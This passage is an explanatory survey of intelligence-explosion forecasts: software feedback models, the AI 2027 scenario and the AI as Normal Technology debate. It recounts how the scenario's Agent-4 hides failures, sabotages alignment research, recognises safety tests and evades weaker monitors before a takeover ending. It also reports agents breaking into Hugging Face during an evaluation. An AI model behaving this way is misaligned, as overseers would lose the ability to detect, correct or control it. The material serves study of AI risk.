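| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% in the last row is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect what researchers have published and the data are too poor for a precise estimate. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

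The efficiency estimate combines four studies whose results differ widely. The most relevant to the model tracks the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions, and implies that algorithms became 3.2 times as efficient each year. The lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 9% a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the science-question study and divides the rest equally among the other three, which yields about 2.5-fold growth in efficiency a year, compared with 2.4-fold growth in research staff. Using the science-question study alone would have raised the return from his central estimate of 1.07 to about 1.4, so the central estimate depends as much on his choice of weights as on the data.

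Since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that METR's test tasks are representative of AI research in length. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR. At that rate, AI would take over about 94% of the remaining human work in 13 months, though Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to better software.

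That seems too fast. A model needs to succeed only half the time to reach a given time horizon, and the tasks have checkable answers. Ord adds that a model's time horizon can become infinite once the model is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if it lacks other abilities such as creativity. The estimate of how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer also rests on 15 tasks of more than four hours. The capability return may therefore be much lower than 3.45, and the remaining human tasks could hold research back more often than they do in the simulations.

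Better data on efficiency progress would help most in predicting whether an explosion occurs in the model. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of this progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

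He suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should limit efficiency, and that cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate. At the top of the interval, the cut would have to be about 60%. Regulators would also have to measure something that companies can easily hide and that researchers don't yet agree on.

### Why the two estimates differ

Both papers put the return to research close to 1, so they largely agree on how fast ideas get harder to find. They differ mainly in what they assume an improvement in AI adds to research.

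On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which raises research effort by about 50%. People still do much of the work, so better AI speeds up only part of it. Tadepalli instead considers the long run, as the share of tasks only people can do shrinks towards zero. If AI ends up doing nearly all the tasks, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. So the loop could have a strength of 0.6 today and reach about 1 later.

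Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the overall effect of better AI on research. This requires few assumptions about how AI does the work, but it can't show how the effect will change. Tadepalli instead derives the effect from a model of research tasks. He can then use historical data to project the effect forward, but only if he has described those tasks correctly. He also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Counting them as part of research effort would lower his efficiency return to about 0.8.

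Neither paper gives a date for an explosion or estimates how hard alignment is. A loop just below 1 should not be very reassuring, because as long as companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, the loop multiplies the resulting growth. On a simple reading of Cunningham and colleagues' equations, a loop of 0.6 makes long-run software progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be with no loop, and a loop of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. Developers who need time to test a model would run short of it well before progress could sustain itself.

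Cunningham and colleagues share the worry that rapid acceleration would leave less time for safeguards and turn small leads into large ones. But their equations describe AI progress as a whole and don't show how rivals would react.

### What the companies report

If the strength of the loop depends on how much research AI already does, the developers' own records should be the best evidence. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divides Anthropic's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. A catalogue like this could replace Tadepalli's indirect estimate from time horizons. But Anthropic published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so he could not use the catalogue and outsiders can't check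 it.

Automating even a large share of research would not necessarily speed it up much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the other three quarters took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported may also be too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Even a real fourfold gain would not speed up progress fourfold. If doubling research effort speeds up progress by 41%, as in the last section's example with λ at 0.5, quadrupling it only doubles the pace.

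OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim describes the kind of work AI can do but doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

All these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things, so they can't show which company is further along. They are most useful for tracking change within one company. If Anthropic kept automating more of its research but didn't progress any faster, that would suggest that the remaining human work or the supply of chips was holding research back.

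### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them about what they thought would happen. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

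Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would worsen every other risk by speeding up AI in general. Seventeen people worried that laws, institutions or human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

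Most participants expected AI to progress gradually, first helping people program, then handling parts of a research project, and finally running the whole research cycle. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven people mentioned a shortage of computing power, and five mentioned a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI.

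That distinction matters for both economic models. In Tadepalli's model, choosing research directions could be one of the tasks that only people can do for a long time. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI's progress in coding could accelerate without AI getting much better at research as a whole. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is early evidence that the obstacle is smaller than many participants thought, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

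The gap between companies and universities is hard to interpret. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail and that their leaders encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion. Academics said that talking about one could damage a career. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that believers are more likely to join those companies. Field and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They did not choose participants at random, one person developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the answers for some of the results. The interviews also predate most of the developments that the companies reported in 2026.

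Many participants expected outsiders to see less as AI research speeds up. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep the AI systems that are best at research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The study's abstract gives a higher count, saying that 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves. One participant reasoned that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, so a company could gain more by using a model than by selling access to it. Others thought the need for revenue would force companies to sell access.

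Participants were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all supported more transparency. One objection was that defining a threshold more precisely moves it further from the danger it is meant to capture. It would also be impossible to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold set at a loop strength of 1, because reasonable inputs to the same formula now give anything from 0.3 to 1.2. Companies could narrow that range by publishing how fast their software becomes more efficient and how much they spend on AI researchers, human researchers and experiments.

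## AI 2027 and forecasting by milestones

Some forecasters estimate when superintelligence will arrive by setting out a chain of milestones, each a more capable system than the last, because estimates of the feedback loop's strength don't give a date. They estimate when the first milestone will arrive, usually from a trend in test results, and then how long each further step will take with AI doing more of the research. Some also write a story in which the milestones happen on particular dates, so they have to say what companies and governments would be doing in the meantime.

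Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential forecast of this kind in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He counted factors of ten in effective compute and argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could happen by 2027. Such a jump might produce an AI that can do an AI researcher's work, and a vast number of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

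In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told such a story almost month by month and published separate forecasts to support it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had also worked at OpenAI. In their scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December.

### Dating the first milestone

The first milestone is a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a leading company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. It must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. It does not have to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

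Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when it would arrive. One started with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for each gap between those tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and vaguer instructions. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people usually discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply on the same page concedes that this happened with chess, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability.

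The other method extended METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Without their smaller adjustments, such as time to make the system fast and cheap, these inputs give the following dates:

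| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doubling time stays constant | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland's date moves by three years depending on whether the curve is steady or accelerating. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon by December 2028. The accelerating curve also makes the date depend very little on how capable AI is now. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the date would have been less than four months later on the accelerating curve, compared with more than two years later on the steady one.

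Critics focused their attacks on this part of the forecast. They also found that a graph the forecasters had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model. The forecasters apologised for the graph and withdrew one of their arguments for an accelerating curve, but they still thought acceleration was possible. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

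The scenario's date was also earlier than the forecasters' own medians. After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He said every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, so they wanted theirs to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

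### From coder to superintelligence

For the later milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, first estimated how long each step would take human researchers with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work:

| Next milestone | Median time with human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI, from start to end of the step | Median date if the coder arrives in March 2027 |
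|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

In the first step, for example, an average speed-up of about 11 times shortens four years to a little over four months. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years, which the forecast reduces to 13 months. These speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors think account for about half of AI progress, so overall progress speeds up only about half as much.

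Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that most of the numbers are guesses. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their interval for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario follows one fairly fast path through this range.

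The speed-ups are high compared with those in the software model. For a similar AI workforce, Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, while Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25. The figures differ partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI copies match the best human researcher, but both are mainly guesses about how much a fixed supply of chips would hold back a huge workforce.

The later speed-ups are even harder to justify. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how research might become 2,500 times as fast, which would fit a year of progress into three and a half hours. AI might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Multiplied together, these improvements give 2,500. All four are conceivable, but any one would be remarkable, and the forecast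 requires something like all four within months.

### The story and the vote

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals begin three to nine months behind. It builds a series of AI systems and uses each to develop the next:

| Date in the story | Leading system | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 times |
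| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3; most human staff can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

China merges its leading AI projects and steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which puts it about two months behind by the autumn. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and the American government sets up a committee with the company's leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

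In the *race* ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, while a Chinese AI with bad aims of its own has the same role in Beijing. Each urges its government to arm against the other, and both countries fill new industrial zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that serves their own aims, and in mid-2030 the system they jointly designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

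In the *slowdown* ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing memories, brings in outside experts and questions the copies separately until their answers conflict. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable system that reasons in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the president restores it by giving the company most of its American rivals' chips. By January 2028 researchers have an aligned system, and three months later its successors reach superintelligence.

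The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. That delay saves humanity only if researchers find a training method that works almost at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then looked for a more hopeful path from the same starting point, but they don't recommend it as a plan. Even in the good ending, a small committee controls the superintelligence, and some of its members have considered using it to take over the world.

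AI 2027 is less pessimistic than Bostrom about whether people can solve alignment, but just as pessimistic about whether they will have time. Which of its two endings happens depends on one vote taken under pressure from a rival, and the models of software progress don't include such a vote.

### How misalignment arises and goes unnoticed

Agent-4 ends up with bad goals that nobody at OpenBrain intended. The company writes a document instructing its systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and early training makes them behave that way. It then trains them much harder to succeed at long, difficult tasks. The company can reward honesty only where it can check the answer, so elsewhere a convincing false answer scores as well as an honest one. Over time the systems learn to value whatever earned high scores, including completing tasks, gaining knowledge and acquiring resources.

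In AI 2027, misalignment develops gradually. Agent-3 flatters its users and hides some of its failures, but it has no long-term plan against the company. As training continues, it is caught lying less often, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's. It does most tasks well but sabotages the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

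Several things make this hard to see. Agent-3 and Agent-4 do much of their thinking in long lists of numbers, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "neuralese", so people can't read their reasoning. The monitoring systems are weaker than Agent-4. Safety tests are shorter and simpler than its normal work, so it can recognise them. Probes for thoughts about deception do sound the alarm, but they have given false alarms before. The best clue is that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly.

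This gives Bostrom's treacherous turn a plausible mechanism, but each step is a guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their account speculation, and think Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent. They also think a real company might not catch such a system at all. But if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, developers would find misalignment much easier to notice. In April 2025 they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, and they expected it to become worthwhile by April 2027. A company that avoided it would give up some performance to keep the ability to check its systems.

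### The revised model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its separate forecasts with one model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up progress less before then. A bug in the old model had exaggerated this speed-up. In an example where the speed-up was supposed to grow from 1.1 to 8.5, the code put the halfway value at 3.1 instead of 1.9. According to a later note by Lifland and Jurkovic, the error had moved the median forecast by about nine months.

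The new model uses trends in computing power and human research labour to project effective compute. It covers the automation of coding, then of *research taste* (the ability to choose good experiments), and finally the growth that follows. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

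At first, the model estimated the date of this milestone from the effective compute an AI would need to reach a sufficiently long time horizon. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project named two large weaknesses in that method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend will bend upwards. The group therefore added two other methods.

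The first, which the group prefers, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift *minus 1* grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

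| Assumption | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| The amount above 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

Present uplift matters most over these ranges, although companies could in principle measure it today. The value of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thinks that range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The value of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey and is probably too high. Evidence for the growth rate is also weak because Anthropic's surveys are hard to compare. An earlier one found a median uplift of 1.25 among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the later figure of 4 is a geometric mean.

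The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. Forecasters still have to guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. This is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit they could have been biased without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before choosing his parameters.

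The group also changed the model so that, for the later milestones, it has to simulate a training run before better software can produce a better AI. This makes very fast take-offs less likely and brings the model closer to Ord's view that the length of each cycle limits the explosion.

### How the forecast has held up

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress up to mid-2026 was about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. These figures depend on which predictions the group counts. Its latest grading leaves out its predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025 because they are old.

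AI 2027 was right that companies would be automating much of their coding by early 2026. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones in mid-2026, and the group now estimates a gap of about seven months. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which does not seem to have happened. The group expected leading companies to be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then, but doubts that they are, since they can't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents. The scenario's largest error was predicting that public attention to AI would grow, which it hasn't on the survey measure the group chose.

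Time horizons have grown faster than originally forecast, but AI's contribution to research has grown more slowly than the scenario assumed. METR estimated the horizon at 50% reliability to be about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half months or less, compared with every 4.5 months in the original forecast. AI's research contribution has fallen short partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. Still, horizons can evidently grow very fast without an equally fast rise in useful work.

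The series is also becoming less useful as a test. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was already at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months is four doublings beyond that, and Lifland's requirement of ten years, at a higher standard of reliability, is more than ten doublings beyond it. Nobody has therefore measured the range of horizons that matters most for predicting when the coder will arrive.

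The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizons. Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. They shortened their timelines slightly again in the next update. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered both figures because the model seemed overconfident.

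Only the first part of the scenario has been tested so far. Even if progress before the automated coder closely matches the scenario, that would be little evidence about whether four years of research would then take four months.

### Why an expert panel says 2050

Other forecasters expect a much later date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

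Some of the gap comes from definitions. An automated coder needs to replace software engineers at one company, while the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those with little data to learn from. The AI Futures Project's forecast also leaves out deliberate delays, because it assumes everyone goes as fast as the technology allows.

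But differing definitions can't explain most of the disagreement. The project separately forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the panel's standard and in some ways stricter. Its original take-off forecast put superintelligence, a later milestone, only about a year after the superhuman coder. Even if expert-level AI came five years after the coder, Lifland's April median for the coder would imply expert-level AI around 2035, about 15 years before the panel's date.

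The rest is a disagreement about whether an AI that can do the coding will soon automate everything else. The panel's answer deserves some weight because it doesn't depend on one model's assumptions. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, is closer to Kokotajlo's view. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That matches Kokotajlo's April date for the automated coder, but a months-long project also involves deciding what to try next, which an automated coder could leave to people.

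## Models in which institutions set the pace

In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company, and the rest of the world has months to react. Two other frameworks from 2025 focus on institutions across society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will adopt AI over decades and can keep it under control as they do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the same institutions could hand over control a little at a time until people had none left, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

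### Why useful technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They divide technological change into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Diffusion* spreads those products through society, as people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Because they think the benefits and dangers of AI come mainly from its use, they expect its effects to be gradual even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on whether the returns to software research are above or below 1.

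The main precedent for these models is electricity. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factories gained much from it only when their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was supposed to predict. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because a car can't safely learn from millions of crashes.

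Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will make human labour unnecessary at any particular moment. Automating a task makes it cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

### What the adoption figures show

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025. Eight months later the share was 22% on the same question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

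Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest such curve through 18% and 22% reaches half of American firms around 2030 and 90% around 2035. Two rounded figures can't support a reliable forecast, but they fit a transition of a decade or more much better than one of a year or two. There is also no sign of a sudden jump. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, reports that firms surveyed around the end of 2025 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which is roughly what happened.

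The level of adoption depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure, around the end of 2025 | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | 50% to 60% |
| Individuals who report using generative AI for work | About 41% |

The last figure comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the others come from the Census study. None of them measures how much work AI does. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

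*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI 2027 forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and the average firm matters little. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today, and in one study 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most in AI 2027 are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know the technology best, face little regulation, and can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works.

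This is a strong objection to using Census data against AI 2027. The survey could show steady growth among restaurants and builders until the month one company automated its research. But the objection doesn't answer the claim about the wider economy. For that, the forecasters rely on a superintelligence that overcomes bureaucratic delays and learns from far less data than present systems need. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it need not take two decades. That is true, but it shows only that faster progress is possible, and a company would still have to build the AI that achieved it.

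### Capability, power and control

Bostrom feared that a system far more intelligent than people would gain power over them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but only modern humans can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and they see AI as another tool. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect those people to keep up in most work that matters.

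"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI can far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. But it predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think the limit is so close to human performance. It points out that superforecasters, and then teams of superforecasters, beat the professional pundits who were the best forecasters known in the 1980s.

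The prediction about persuasion already looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to believe that human persuaders were near the limit of persuasiveness, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly.

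Narayanan and Kapoor are confident about safety because they think organisations can prevent capable systems from acquiring power. Organisations can give an AI only the access its task requires, monitor and audit it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks and supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They think companies will mostly want these controls anyway, because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation can cover cases where the mistakes harm someone else.

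Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI to earn access step by step, so a robot that steals paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. But a system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well enough to pass each step. They treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on outside defences if they miss it.

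The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems near human level but expects them to fail against much stronger ones. It compares them to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a national intelligence agency. The comparison is fair only if AI eventually becomes that much more capable than people with AI tools, the point on which the two sides disagree.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had decided to trust them with a consequential job. This counts against the idea that danger comes mainly from deployment and that adoption filters out bad systems. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, which supports the case for strong defences outside the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed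 forces may have the strongest reasons to adopt AI quickly and to give it power.

### Resilience or restriction

*Non-proliferation* means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, mainly because they think restrictions won't stop powerful AI from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them.

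In May 2026 they explained how this relates to slow diffusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the dangers. They answered that the two arguments had always been separate. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before causing harm. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

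Here they rely on the history of computer security. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. They want governments to fund similar testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would provide at most a little time to prepare. They accept that this time could be useful, and that the American government has so far done little to build resilience.

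Some of these measures, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, help whatever AI turns out to be, but others don't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so governments may not be able to change course on this policy.

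They also reject using probabilities of catastrophe to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to base them on. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 the prediction of a global coronavirus pandemic also rested on unproven assumptions, and that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

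### What would show that AI is not normal

Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 forecasters looked for near-term predictions on which they disagreed, but found few. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both sides thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029, so neither outcome would count against either view.

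The forecasters expect strong AGI soon after AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be developed in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long use in the real world. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, and have written that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They give no date for what comes after their own scenario, though they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

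*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a simpler criticism, that AI isn't necessarily continuous with earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. Kulveit and colleagues start from a similar idea, assuming no sudden jump in capability, and ask what happens if gradual adoption never stops.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by giving two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. The first is that people can steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because institutions have needed people in every society so far.

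- **The economy** produces what people want because people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output.
- **Culture** spreads through people. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs could become.
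- **States** need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse.

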